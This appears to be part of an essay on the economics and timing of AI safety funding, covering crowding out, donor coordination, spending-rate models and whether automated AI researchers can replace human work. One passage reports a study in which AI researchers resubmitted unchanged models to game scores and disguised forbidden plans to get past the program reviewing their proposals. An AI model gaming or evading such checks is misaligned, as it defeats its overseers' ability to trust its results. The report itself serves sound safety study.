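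Companies may respond differently from donors. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) studied medical research grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The NIH ranks applications by score and funds them in order until the budget runs out. Applications just above and just below the cut-off are about equally good, so luck largely determines how many of these borderline grants a research area wins. The study compared lucky and unlucky areas between 1980 and 2005, and counted the related patents that companies obtained up to 2012.

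An extra $10 million of public money for an area led to about 2.7 more company patents. The 95% interval for this estimate only just includes zero, and a different method that compared areas over time gave 3.2 patents with a much smaller margin of error. Full crowding out, where public money simply replaces company research, looks unlikely because it would have produced no increase.

But Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge that companies might have obtained more patents even while cutting their research budgets, because NIH grants showed them which ideas were promising and trained scientists they later hired. This possibility matters little to someone who cares about results rather than budgets. A greater difficulty in applying the study to AI safety is that drug companies can sell what they discover. AI companies have a similar reason to build on research that makes their products more reliable,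 but much less reason to build on research that mainly protects outsiders.

The response may also come too late. Only 20% of the NIH grants awarded between 1980 and 1985 had produced research relevant to a patent within ten years. The share was on track to reach almost 40% for grants awarded between 1991 and 1995. AI companies probably adopt new ideas faster than drug companies, but a researcher who expects a deadline in 2030 shouldn't count on a response that takes a decade.

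The third study, *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019), measured company spending directly in 26 industries in developed countries over 23 years, and in French firms from 1980 to 2015. Because governments might give research money to industries that are about to grow anyway, the study used national changes in defence research funding, such as the American increase after the attacks of September 2001, and assumed that each industry received its usual share. These changes depend more on wars and elections than on the prospects of any one industry.

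A 10% rise in government-funded research led companies to spend about 5% more of their own money. In American aerospace, $3.0 billion of defence research in 2002 brought in an estimated $1.9 billion of private research, or 64 cents per public dollar. Moretti and colleagues suggest three possible reasons:

- Public money may pay for laboratories and training that companies can also use for their own projects.
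- Discoveries may spread to other firms.
- Some firms may have good projects but be unable to borrow enough to pay for them.

They expect the opposite if only a few engineers can do the work, because public projects then hire those engineers away from private ones and total research doesn't grow.

A 5% increase in company spending is little money if companies spend little to begin with. Suppose companies spend $400 million a year on AI safety and philanthropists spend $1.6 billion. If the defence result applied, an extra $160 million from philanthropists would lead companies to add about $21 million, or 13 cents per dollar. Even this could be too high, because experienced safety researchers are scarce. If a nonprofit uses a grant to recruit three people from a company's safety team, it may only have moved their research to a new employer without adding to the total.

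None of these studies can supply *k* for a particular safety project. Together, they suggest that crowding out is likely when a project competes with existing work for donors or staff, and that some crowding in is likely when companies can use the results in their products. They give little support for assuming *k* = −1 by default.

### Whether a small donor merely saves a large one money

Coefficient Giving handles about three quarters of philanthropic money for AI safety, so a small donor may reasonably wonder whether it would have funded the group she chose anyway. If so, her $10,000 frees $10,000 for Coefficient Giving's next-best grant. Her gift is then worth as much as that grant, which isn't a bad result, but her careful choice of recipient made no difference.

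Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) argues that other donors can do better than this. Some of its reasons are the gaps in what Good Ventures will fund, discussed earlier. Another is that money from different sources isn't interchangeable. A group working on European policy benefits from recognisably European donors, and a conservative think tank benefits from conservative ones. Coefficient Giving also admits to mistakes that independent funders can correct. It was slow to increase its technical grants as AI improved, and was glad that the separate AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had already been making some.

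Other donors can even lead Good Ventures to give more to a group. Many of its top grantees want no single source to provide most of their budget, so a dollar from someone else may allow Good Ventures to give about a dollar more. Suppose one of these grantees does 3 units of good per dollar, and Good Ventures' marginal grant does 1. The donor's dollar brings the grantee $2, which does 6 units of good, but Good Ventures' dollar would have done 1 unit elsewhere, so the net gain is 5 units. If the grantee were no better than the marginal grant, the match would add nothing.

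Coefficient Giving advises donors and wants more of them, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The comments under *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 recruitment post by one of its staff, help test the claim. A commenter who sometimes makes grants for a smaller fund named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million, and asked how they could still be short of money when Coefficient Giving had so much to give. Another reader pointed out that Coefficient Giving had funded almost all of them, mostly within the past year. One of its grantmakers offered several general reasons for such gaps, and the effect of a small donor's gift depends on which one applies.

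| Why a good group still lacks money | What the large funder probably does after a small donor gives | What the gift achieves |
|---|---|---|
| It wants a wider range of donors | Gives the same or more | Its full value, perhaps with a match |
| Its next project falls below the large funder's standard | Nothing | A project that the large funder thinks is worth less than its other grants |
| It has only recently found a use for more money | Gives less at the next renewal | The same work, but sooner |
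| It is waiting for a review | Gives less after the review | The same work, but sooner |

Donors can often find out the reason by asking the group when it last applied and what the funder said. They should also ask whether the large funder is short of money or staff. According to the recruitment post, hiring one fewer grantmaker usually leaves millions of dollars in an account for another year. If so, saving the funder money does little good, because the savings will sit in the account too. A small donor can add more by investigating groups that the large funder has no time to review.

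### Funding as a game between several funders

One way to plan AI safety spending is to assume a single funder controls all the money and find the schedule that does the most good. A 2022 model did this with equations for how research and influence build up over time. An economist who reviewed it thought the approach was largely on the right track for someone who could allocate the entire budget, provided that nothing this person did would change how AI companies and others behaved.

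A funder who controls only part of the money faces a game instead. Her best choice depends on what the others will do, which depends on what they expect from her. The economist warned that such games soon become too hard to solve as one adds realistic detail, and he wasn't sure which approach suited AI safety better. One of the model's creators replied that a single funder was a good enough approximation, because people in the field share the goal of avoiding a catastrophe.

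When the foundation and the heiress decide at the same time, they give $60 million in total. If the foundation can announce its decision first and stick to it, its best move is to give nothing. The heiress then gives $45 million, and the foundation keeps all of its $90 million. The foundation does better by its own standard (90 × 45 = 4,050, against 60 × 60 = 3,600), but research gets $15 million less. The heiress would also like to commit first to giving nothing. If each waits for the other to give in, the research may get nothing for years.

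This conflict arises because, apart from safety research, each funder cares only about its own causes. If the foundation valued the heiress's causes as much as its own, it would gain nothing by making her pay. Shared goals therefore make the single-funder approximation more reasonable, but funders must agree on the alternatives to safety research as well as on its importance. The approximation will probably become less accurate if Anthropic's founders and staff give on a large scale, since they may disagree with Coefficient Giving about both.

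So far, Coefficient Giving has responded to these expected donors by giving more now, the opposite of what the simple model predicts. *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* explains that Coefficient Giving is doing this partly because new donors may arrive. Organisations need time to hire and expand, so money they receive today prepares them to use later money well. Others' donations therefore make one's own more useful, whereas the model assumes they replace one's own. Coefficient Giving is also giving more because it expects very capable AI sooner than it used to.

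Funders can avoid some of the waste by telling one another their plans. One reader of the recruitment post suggested that Coefficient Giving tell the smaller fund why it hadn't fully funded each applicant. The smaller fund could then tell whether the reason was quality or a long queue. But disclosure can also encourage free riding, because a group's other donors may give less once they know that a large funder has promised to cover any shortfall.

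### Whether someone else will take the job

Researchers face a similar problem. If a researcher turns down a post at a safety organisation, someone else may do nearly the same work. Effective altruists call this replaceability and have discussed it since at least Christiano's *Replaceability* (2013).

A simple version of the argument compares the researcher only with the runner-up, and this usually underestimates the good she adds by taking the post. If she would do 100 units of good in it and he would do 90, the difference is only 10. But the employer might have left the post empty without her, and the runner-up can do other work if she takes it.

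Suppose that if she declines, there is a 60% chance that the runner-up takes the post and does 90 units of good, and a 40% chance that the post stays empty and he does 70 units in his other job. The expected total is then 82 units. If she accepts, she does 100 units in the post and he does 70 in his other job, for a total of 170. Her acceptance therefore adds 88 units, before subtracting the good she would have done elsewhere. If she would have done 60 units elsewhere, taking the post is still better by 28 units.

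The chance that a post stays empty varies widely. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, when a strong candidate turns down an offer from Coefficient Giving, the result is often one fewer grantmaker rather than a slightly worse one. The organisation regularly hires fewer people than it planned. A new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, but she should not get credit for all the good that money does. If the money would otherwise wait a year, her contribution is to get it spent a year earlier, which matters most when the deadline is near.

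Some commenters doubted the claimed shortage because so many bright people apply for such jobs. One complained that organisations appeal for applicants and then reject nearly all of them. Coefficient Giving replied that it sometimes hires people straight from university, but another reader noticed that its examples had all studied at Harvard or Oxford. A shortage can exist despite the rejections, because an employer with a high standard can turn away hundreds of people and still leave a post empty. In that case, an applicant who meets the standard is hard to replace, while one who falls just short adds little by applying again.

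Founders may be even harder to replace. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* reports that most useful activities in the field have no significant project behind them, mainly because funders receive no promising applications. Replaceability may give someone two reasons to leave a popular job at an AI company and start such a project, since the company can probably fill her old post and nobody else was about to start the project. Coefficient Giving is recruiting here too, and can only guess which projects would have started without its help.

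### How early work can redirect larger sums

Early researchers can also redirect money that others would have spent anyway, by showing that a method works, training people whom companies and governments later hire, or setting out a research agenda that others adopt.

Coefficient Giving lists several examples among its own grantees. Redwood Research, a nonprofit laboratory, developed early methods for keeping AI systems under control even if they try to get round their safeguards, and the UK's AI Security Institute now works on such methods too. With Coefficient Giving's support, a group at Stanford created Cybench, a test of how well AI models carry out cyberattacks. Testers now commonly use it on new models before companies release them. MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, reports that 80% of its former participants went on to work in AI safety and security,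 some at AI companies or in the US government.

These are a funder's accounts of its own successes, and they don't show what would have happened otherwise. The 80% figure is particularly easy to misread because MATS selects people who are already keen to enter the field, many of whom would have done so without it. A fairer test would compare participants with applicants who narrowly missed a place, much as Azoulay and colleagues compared research areas that were lucky or unlucky at the NIH's cut-off.

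An assessor should value redirected money by how much more good it does in its new use than it would have done in its old one. Suppose a $1 million demonstration has a 2% chance of persuading governments to move $200 million from research that does 1 unit of good per million dollars to research that does 3. The expected gain is 0.02 × 200 × 2, or 8 units, whereas spending the $1 million directly on the better research would gain 3. Crediting the demonstration with the full value of the redirected research would give 12 units, which is 50% too high. If the governments would have switched two years later anyway, the assessor should count only the gain from the money they spend in those two years.

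Information can also bring in money that wasn't going to charity yet. After a forum post described gaps in AI safety funding, one reader wrote that it had convinced them to sell $200,000 more of their OpenAI shares than planned, to donate quickly. Smaller donors can have a similar effect by paying for a new organisation's first months and then recommending it to a large funder. In both cases, the value of spending early depends partly on how soon the other funders would have found out for themselves.

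### Safety work that lets companies and governments do less

Visible early work could also lead others to do less. A company that gets free safety tests from a nonprofit may shrink its own testing team. A government that sees a busy research field may decide it needn't pay for research or pass a law. Voters may also worry less, especially if the company can point to respected outside partners.

Suppose a company would have spent $20 million on testing, and a nonprofit does $5 million of it for free. If the company cuts its own budget by $5 million, the total amount of testing stays the same. The nonprofit's work may still have some benefit, because people have more reason to trust an independent test. But the company may spend the $5 million it saved on making its models more capable before anyone knows how to make them safe. In that case *v* could be negative, and so could the value of the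 nonprofit's work. If *k* is −0.5, for example, the work does net harm if a dollar of the company's other spending does more harm than a dollar of safety work does good.

There is little direct evidence of how often crowding out happens. Azoulay and colleagues mention the possibility that public grants subsidise research that companies would have done anyway, but their results suggest that this is not generally true in medicine. The modeller who defended the single-funder approach was fairly sure that outside safety work had not led AI companies to neglect safety, because he thought it barely affected them. If he is right, outside work has caused little crowding out, but also little crowding in. If companies pay enough attention to a nonprofit's work to copy its methods, they may also use that work as a reason to spend less.

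The danger is greatest for work that companies would otherwise have to do themselves, such as routine testing before a release. It is smaller for research on harms that companies have little reason to prevent, because they spend hardly anything on it that they could cut. Evaluators and governments can also set conditions, much as a funder can require a charity to keep raising money. An institute could refuse to test a model until its developer has published its own results, or a law could require a minimum amount of testing that outside tests don't count towards. Refusing to test a model only puts pressure on a developer that wants the institute's approval, so the institute should agree on such terms with the developer before testing starts.

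## Deciding whether to do the work now or leave it until later

A project can be worth doing but better left until later. Suppose a researcher wants to develop a method for correcting faults in advanced AI systems and to train ten students, and can do one job in 2027 and the other in 2032. The formulas so far don't show which she should do first, because in them a unit of work adds the same amount to the total, *r*, whenever she does it. She also needs to know how much the value of each job depends on when she does it.

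### Nearsightedness and the reasons to start early

Ord gives one main reason to wait, which he calls nearsightedness. The further away a danger is, the less people know about what form it will take and what would help. Someone who spends ten years on the safety of self-improving AI may later find that a different part of the problem mattered more, or that regulation would have done more good than research. Even if she chose well, better tools might later have made the same work much easier. She couldn't reasonably have predicted this, but waiting would have made her less dependent on luck.

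Against this, he sets four reasons to start early:

- Course setting means working out whether a large effort is going in the right direction, and redirecting it if it isn't. The sooner this happens, the less work goes to waste.
- Self-improvement covers skills, influence and efficiency that last and cost little to maintain. A degree is worth more at the start of a career than near the end.
- Growth means using present work to increase the amount of work available later. Ord thinks an hour spent persuading others to join could produce a hundred hours of later work, at least until the people who are easiest to reach have joined. He warns that a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse.
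- Serial depth matters when research steps must follow one another, as the storeys of a skyscraper do. Extra people at the end can't make up for a late start.

Ord is least certain about serial depth, because the business examples he knows of suggest starting only a couple of years ahead. He finds it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 would be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, and that work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much as that later research. If both guesses are right, an hour spent on growth or direction in 2014 could be worth a hundred times as much as an hour spent on specific research.

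Ord therefore advised people to concentrate on direction, skills and growth for the next decade, and to leave most research on specific risks until after that. His advice relied on a survey in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. He allowed for some early research, for example to find out whether a risk was real, or because a movement with nothing concrete to show would struggle to survive. One reader argued more strongly for doing some research early, saying that people who only talk about doing research attract others who like to talk about it.

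The decade he had in mind ended in 2024. Someone who accepts his reasoning but expects a deadline around 2030 should probably now favour specific research, because little time is left to benefit from growth and the systems that need fixing have become much easier to study.

In January 2026, Toby Tremlett recommended the essay to EA Forum readers again and asked whether the movement should have put more into community growth and less into research over the past decade. Three people replied briefly. One thought the movement still had too little talent and power for such big problems, and that successful growth projects had repeatedly lost people and money. Another wished the movement had recruited like the School for Moral Ambition, which gets students to consider meaningful careers instead of highly paid ones. The third said her answer mostly reflected her view that people who expect advanced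 AI soon have too much influence on the discussion.

None of these comments includes an estimate of what more growth would have achieved, so they can't settle whether Ord's advice was right. RLHF came from specific research in the decade when Ord recommended mostly other work. This counts somewhat against his advice, but only to the extent that companies wouldn't have developed RLHF as soon without that research.

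### Why an uncertain deadline favours early work

Early work has another advantage when nobody knows the deadline, because it is ready for every deadline that comes after it. Take the three deadlines from the earlier forecast, the ends of 2028, 2030 and 2035, and suppose they are equally likely. If others' spending grows by 60% a year, the totals are $8.3 billion, $25 billion and $291 billion. Research finished in 2027 helps in all three cases, while research done in 2032 helps only in the last. Under logarithmic returns, an extra unit is worth an amount proportional to 1/*r* in each case where it arrives in time:

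- work done in 2027: 1/8.3 + 1/25 + 1/291 = 0.164
- work done in 2032: 1/291 = 0.0034

The early work is worth about 48 times as much as the late work. Even if nearsightedness cut its value to a tenth, it would still be worth almost five times as much.

If spending doesn't grow, the totals are $4.8 billion, $8 billion and $16 billion. Early work is then worth only 6.3 times as much as late work before the nearsightedness cut and about 0.6 times as much after it, so waiting is better. Heavy investment by others therefore lowers the value of both early and late work, but lowers the value of late work far more.

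This depends on a real chance of a near deadline. If the 2028 and 2030 deadlines had only a 1% chance each, early work would be worth 1.5 times as much in the case with 60% growth, and even mild nearsightedness would favour waiting. However, a flat tenfold cut is probably too harsh for near deadlines, because someone who works in 2027 on systems that will be in use in 2028 already knows roughly what they will look like.

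### Preparing for early or late AI

Researchers also have to choose whether to prepare for AI that arrives early or late. In 2015, Cotton-Barratt built two models to compare work people do now for AI that arrives "soon", meaning by 2035, with work they do now for AI that arrives "later", between 2035 and 2085. To prepare for early arrival, someone might look for ways to give an AI system human values. Encouraging students to enter the field might be a way to prepare for late arrival.

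His direct-value model assumes that extra work doesn't change how much others do. Since marginal value is then proportional to 1/*r*, the value of soon-focused work divided by the value of later-focused work is:

(*p*ₛ ÷ *p*ₗ) × (*n*ₛ ÷ *n*ₗ) × (*r*ₗ ÷ *r*ₛ)

His growth model keeps the ratio of probabilities but replaces the other two factors with *h*ₗ ÷ *h*ₛ. The estimates came from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

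| Factor | What it compares | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p*ₛ ÷ *p*ₗ | The chance that AI arrives soon with the chance that it arrives later | 0.22 | 0.17 to 1.7 |
| *n*ₛ ÷ *n*ₗ | How relevant present work will be in each case | 1.5 | 0.5 to 3 |
| *r*ₗ ÷ *r*ₛ | The total work on each problem by the time people need a solution | 10 | 1.4 to 30 |
| *h*ₗ ÷ *h*ₛ | The work that people had already done on each problem by 2015 | 3 | 1 to 10 |

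The direct-value model gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so extra work aimed at early AI was worth about three times as much as extra work aimed at later AI. Early AI seemed much less likely, but people had a better idea of how to prepare for it and expected far less competition from other researchers.

In the growth model, work done now leads to more work later, so someone who raises the total done so far by 1% also raises the total at every later date by 1%. With logarithmic returns, a 1% rise adds the same chance of success whether the deadline is near or far, so the size of the future field no longer matters. The amount of work needed for a 1% rise still matters, and it was three times as large for the later problem because people had already done three times as much work on it. The result is 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes later-focused work about one and a half times as valuable.

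The models differ mainly in where future work comes from. In the direct-value model, it arrives whatever anyone does now and dilutes present work on the later problem by a factor of ten, whereas in the growth model, present work helps bring it about. The growth model also leaves out nearsightedness, and including that factor of 1.5 would bring the ratio to 0.99, making the two options almost equal. Cotton-Barratt meant the models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them.

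Cotton-Barratt's inputs were researchers' guesses, eight for the first factor and five for each of the others. The direct-value model gives answers from 0.12 to 153, depending on which guesses are used. He concluded only that neither kind of work was several orders of magnitude better than the other, and that people might be investing too little in preparing for early AI. He suspected that they avoided it partly because they would look silly if AI didn't arrive early.

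The factor of 0.22 now looks much too low. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) reports that in October 2022, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 25% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI with roughly human-level abilities across the board) by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2040. Those figures imply a ratio of at least a third, and at a third the growth model favours neither period. If the two periods are equally likely and the other medians still hold, the models give 15 and 3, so both favour preparing for early AI.

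Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, makes a similar comparison with newer dates. It considers how much good someone could do if AI systems automate all AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, leaving aside how likely each scenario is. By 2027, governments will probably have spent little on preventing an AI takeover. By 2035 they will have had time to spend more, but people who prepare for that date will also have had longer to recruit, learn and invest.

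The note adds the value of the future that people would save, which Cotton-Barratt left out. Forethought estimates that if humanity avoids a takeover, the future is worth 30–50% more in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case, largely because a slower transition makes it harder for a few people to seize power. Someone who can lower the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 case would need to lower it by about 1.5 points in the 2027 case to do more good there. According to the note, experienced researchers who can start immediately plausibly meet this condition, but donors probably have more influence in the 2035 case because new organisations need time to put money to use.

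A researcher may not have to choose strictly between work aimed at early AI and work aimed at late AI. One commenter on *broad timelines* expects work aimed at early AI to carry over well if AI arrives later, but thinks work aimed at late AI carries over less well if AI arrives early. For example, a method tested on present systems may still be useful in 2035, whereas a recruitment drive in secondary schools will have produced few researchers by 2028.

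### How fast a funder should spend

Donors face the same choice with money, which they can invest while they wait. The 2022 model that treats all AI safety money as belonging to a single funder is Cook and Corlouer's. Each year the funder divides the money between research, influence over AI developers, and savings. In the simplest version, which leaves out influence:

- yearly change in money = *i* × *M* − *x*
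- yearly change in research = *x*^0.3
- chance of success if AGI arrives now = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*l*(*R* − *R*₀)))

*M* is the money, *i* the rate of return, *x* the year's spending and *R* the stock of research. *R*₀ is the stock that gives a 50% chance of success, and *l* sets how steeply the chance rises around that point. With an exponent of 0.3, doubling a year's spending produces only 23% more research that year, which is a reason to spread spending out. The funder chooses the spending schedule with the best chance of success, averaged over the possible arrival dates. In the full version, influence halves in less than three years without further spending, and it becomes more expensive as others compete for it.

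The table gives the best average spending for 2022–2030, as a percentage of the funder's capital each year. A range means the write-up gives slightly different figures in different places.

| Difficulty of making AGI safe | AGI most likely around 2030 | Around 2040 | Around 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

At the time, funders were spending at most 3% a year. In a later check that varied nearly all the inputs at random, the best constant rate was 4–6%. If the funder could change the rate once, in 2030, the best plan was to spend about 8% a year before then and 6% after. The check used few samples, but all of these rates were higher than what funders were spending.

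The model had about 40 adjustable inputs, and some soon went out of date. It assumed that the effective altruism movement had $32.3 billion, but $17 billion of that was Bankman-Fried's fortune, which was lost within weeks of publication. Without his money, the movement's capital would have grown by about 7% a year since 2015, instead of the 21% that Cook and Corlouer calculated. They had tested slower growth and found that it lowered the best spending rate, but that this was still above the actual rate.

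Cook and Corlouer think the model's biggest weakness is that it handles outsiders' research poorly. They suggest that if outsiders do little research, it can be left out of the model, and if they do a lot, the funder's schedule hardly matters. Most of the interesting cases lie in between. A rough adjustment is to treat the chance that someone else solves the problem as a higher discount rate, so that success in later years counts for less. This favors spending sooner, because money saved for later is more likely to pay for work that is no longer needed. But the model can't be used to recommend spending less on AI safety overall, since it includes no other use for the money.

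They also assumed that if a clear warning showed AGI was only months away, doubling the research budget would produce only about 4% more research, because only a few people inside the leading companies could do anything useful. That assumption would be much too pessimistic if donors could pay for thousands of capable AI systems to do the research.

### Giving before new donors arrive

Kaufman (2025), in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, makes a simpler case for early spending. Suppose other donors will give a charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year, and he has $200,000 to give. If he splits it equally between the years, the charity has $1.1 million and then $10.1 million. Giving the second $100,000 this year instead raises this year's budget by 9% and lowers next year's by only 1%. If returns to each year's budget are logarithmic, that $100,000 does almost nine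 times as much good this year as it would next year.

The formula based on total expected investment would show no gain, because the total is $11.2 million either way. Kaufman's argument depends instead on organisations needing time to expand, so it is strongest for groups that would use the money to prepare for growth, and weak for a group that already has all the staff it could manage.

Some readers questioned whether the money would come. Dickens guessed that Anthropic had a 30% chance of listing its shares by the end of 2028 and a 50% chance of never listing them. Anthropic listed them less than a year later. Another reader expected the donations to be disappointing because people who become rich while young rarely give millions away. If the new donations are small, people who donated early will have lost the chance to fill the remaining gap, which makes Kaufman's argument much weaker.

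Vasco Grilo raised a different objection. Large funders can also anticipate the new donors, and should already be moving money toward years when it would do more good. If they did this perfectly, small donors would gain nothing by changing when they give. Coefficient Giving's recent increase in grants has probably removed some of the benefit of doing so, but its shortage of grantmakers and the limits on what it can fund make a complete adjustment unlikely.

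David Manheim, another commenter, pointed out that the answer depends on the cause. He expected a lot of new money for interpretability but little for campaigns to pause AI. If new donors won't support a campaign, their arrival is no reason to fund it early. Manheim's example of a promising early bet was a risky animal-welfare start-up that could be ready to use the new money when it arrives.

### AI systems as later researchers

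AI systems may do much of the research before the deadline. An assessor should include their work in *r* and weight it by relevance, as she would anyone else's. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), an AI researcher cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human participants earned $150 an hour.

Suppose that people will spend $200 million on a topic before the deadline, and that AI systems will do another $50 million of work on it. If an hour of their work is as useful as an hour of human work, the $50 million buys as much as $1.9 billion spent on people. The total rises to about $2.1 billion, and an extra dollar of human research is worth a tenth as much as before. If AI systems can't do useful work on the topic at all, the total stays at $200 million. (The $4 leaves out the cost of running the experiments, so the real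 difference in price is smaller.)

Chen and colleagues tested the systems on ten known faults, including deception, flattery of users and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, and tried each method on a small AI model for about 30 minutes. A separate program scored the results on three to five public tests and rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. Claude never saw the test questions and could not copy answers from a stronger model.

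The best-scoring methods reduced all ten faults, including on a further test hidden from the AI researchers. The methods chosen for further trials also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. For seven of the faults, 28 people with experience in AI safety submitted ideas after up to eight hours' work each. The AI researchers beat the best human idea for all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Running five of them for that long would cost about $130, at $4 an hour each.

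The comparison was unfair to the human participants because they couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the AIs' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. In a further experiment, which is more informative about the value of human ideas, thirty runs that began from a person's idea did no better than thirty in which the AIs chose their own direction. This suggests that proposing a training method for a fault that people can already measure is becoming very easy. Two of the three authors work at Anthropic or belong to its fellowship programme, and the study used Anthropic's models, so an independent replication would be valuable.

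*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, on a different kind of task, answering the main questions of two unpublished papers. One was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when data has changed. For each question, the model had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs and a further budget for experiments. The original researchers graded the model's papers as if for a leading conference, and gave one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

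The system did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, without human help. It failed mainly through poor judgement. In the study of personalities, it planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Its own reviews never recommended acceptance, but it responded to criticism by adding qualifications instead of trying something new. It also left more than half of its running budget unspent. A repeat of the data question with another company's model, GPT-5.6 Sol, produced much the same failures.

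Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI system had written them, and might have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the study's designers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The team plans to repeat the study with newer models, which may do better.

Both studies used Claude Opus 4.8, so the tasks probably explain more of the difference in results than the model does. Chen and colleagues gave it a score to improve and let it try repeatedly, while Kirgis and colleagues asked it to decide for itself what would count as a good answer. For the next few years, an assessor could therefore count a lot of cheap AI work towards *r* where a reliable score exists, and much less where one doesn't. She should revise these estimates with each new generation of models.

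### Human work that has to come first

The table applies these results to several kinds of safety research. Its judgements are provisional, especially where they rely on weaknesses of the models tested in 2026.

| Work | What AI systems can do | When people should do it |
|---|---|---|
| Improving a model's score on an existing test | Much of it, within hours | Leave it, unless someone needs the result now |
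| Building a test for a fault that nobody can measure | Help with the code, but they have no score to improve | Start now |
| Looking for new or rare faults | Unclear | Start now |
| Checking whether AI researchers' results are honest | Some of it, but their reports need independent checks | Before anyone relies on the results |
| Choosing questions and judging open-ended answers | Suggest reasonable ideas, but they gave up on them too early | Now, and compare with newer models later |

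Chen and colleagues propose a similar division of labour, in which people choose or build the tests, AI systems search for methods, and people refine what the systems find. Good tests matter a great deal. When the AI systems worked towards a single test, their methods didn't carry over to others. Some faults have no test because they are new, or because they were too minor in earlier models for anyone to build one, and a company can't optimise against those faults however many AI systems it runs.

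Published human research also helped the AI systems. When Chen and colleagues removed the stage in which they surveyed earlier papers, the share of possible improvement the systems achieved on flattery fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. Each version was run once, so this result is only suggestive. But 98% of the methods the systems proposed for flattery built on the same published approach. Later AI work may therefore make early papers more valuable rather than less, if the papers contain ideas the systems wouldn't have found themselves.

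People will also need ways to catch cheating. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the AI researcher resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a lucky score, but in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan to get it past the program that reviewed its proposals. None of the methods the study reported came from cheating. Chen and colleagues point out that their systems weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that one that tried harder might tamper with the scoring. The danger is greater on tasks without a clear score, where a human judge could miss an error altogether.

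There is a reasonable case for leaving even this work until later. Tests go out of date as models improve, so a test built in 2027 may be too easy by 2030. AI systems may also learn to build tests themselves, and Chen and colleagues suggest research on turning a few examples of a new fault into a full evaluation. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers raised many of the same criticisms as the human experts. This is encouraging, but both papers they reviewed were bad, so we can't tell whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

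The time needed to prepare a test may matter more than the test's cost. Suppose capable AI researchers become available a year before the deadline, and people need 18 months to find a fault, agree on how to measure it and show that the measurement is sound. If people start only when the AI researchers become available, they finish six months after the deadline, and the AI researchers never get to work on the fault. If they start a year earlier, the AI researchers have six months to look for a remedy, about ninety times the 48 hours they had in Chen and colleagues' study.

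## Past risks on which large investment arrived

A few specialists worried about asteroid impacts, the year 2000 computer fault and the threat of quantum computers to encryption long before anyone paid for much work on them. Governments and companies later put far more money into all three. These cases give some evidence of what late investment can achieve, and of what it would have achieved without the earlier work.

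### Asteroid impacts

An asteroid more than a kilometre across could alter the global climate and threaten civilisation. Chapman (1998), in *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard*, estimated that one hits the Earth about every 100,000 years, or a 1 in 1,000 chance per century. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path decades ahead once they have found it, so the first task is to search the sky for asteroids.

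The first major search for near-Earth objects began in 1973, according to The Space Review's *A History of Near-Earth Objects Research*. Eleanor Helin and Gene Shoemaker used a small telescope on Palomar Mountain in California to photograph the same patch of sky more than once, then looked by eye for anything that had moved. The Spacewatch team at the University of Arizona switched to an electronic camera in 1984 and reported the first automated discovery in 1990 (Jedicke, Granvik and colleagues, 2015, *Surveys, Astrometric Follow-up & Population Statistics*). Spacewatch's founders started it to gather statistics on comets and asteroids throughout the solar system, rather than to protect the Earth, according to Landis, Johnson and Fast in *NASA's Near-Earth Object (NEO) Observations Program*.

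These efforts were small and found few large asteroids. In the mid-1990s, NASA's *NEO Survey Workgroup Report* estimated that there were about 2,000 near-Earth objects larger than a kilometre and that astronomers had found only 7% of them. NASA had already proposed a network of six new telescopes, which would have cost about $50 million to build and $10 million to $15 million a year to run, but nobody built it.

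In July 1994, fragments of a comet hit Jupiter and left scars visible from Earth for months. Congress asked for a ten-year search that same week. NASA effectively rejected the resulting committee's advice in 1995, but in May 1998 it committed to finding 90% of the kilometre-sized objects within ten years. Landis et al. call this a directive from Congress. The astronomers whose letters appear in Morrison (2000, *NEO News*) describe it as a promise NASA made at a congressional hearing, along with an increase in the search budget to about $3.5 million a year.

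Astronomers reached the goal at the end of 2010, about two and a half years late. Spaceflight Now's *Panel* put the cost of NASA's searches at about $4 million a year in 2002, and Foust, a space journalist, reported about the same budget for 2009. At that rate, reaching the goal cost NASA roughly $50 million, whereas the six telescopes would have cost $150 million to $200 million over ten years. (They would also have found many more of the smaller asteroids.)

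The search was cheap partly because other people had already paid for much of the technology. The most productive team, LINEAR, found more than a third of all the large asteroids, using telescopes designed as prototypes for tracking debris in orbit and sensors developed for the US Air Force. There was also less to find than expected, because by 2000 astronomers had cut their estimate of the number of large asteroids from 2,000 to about 900.

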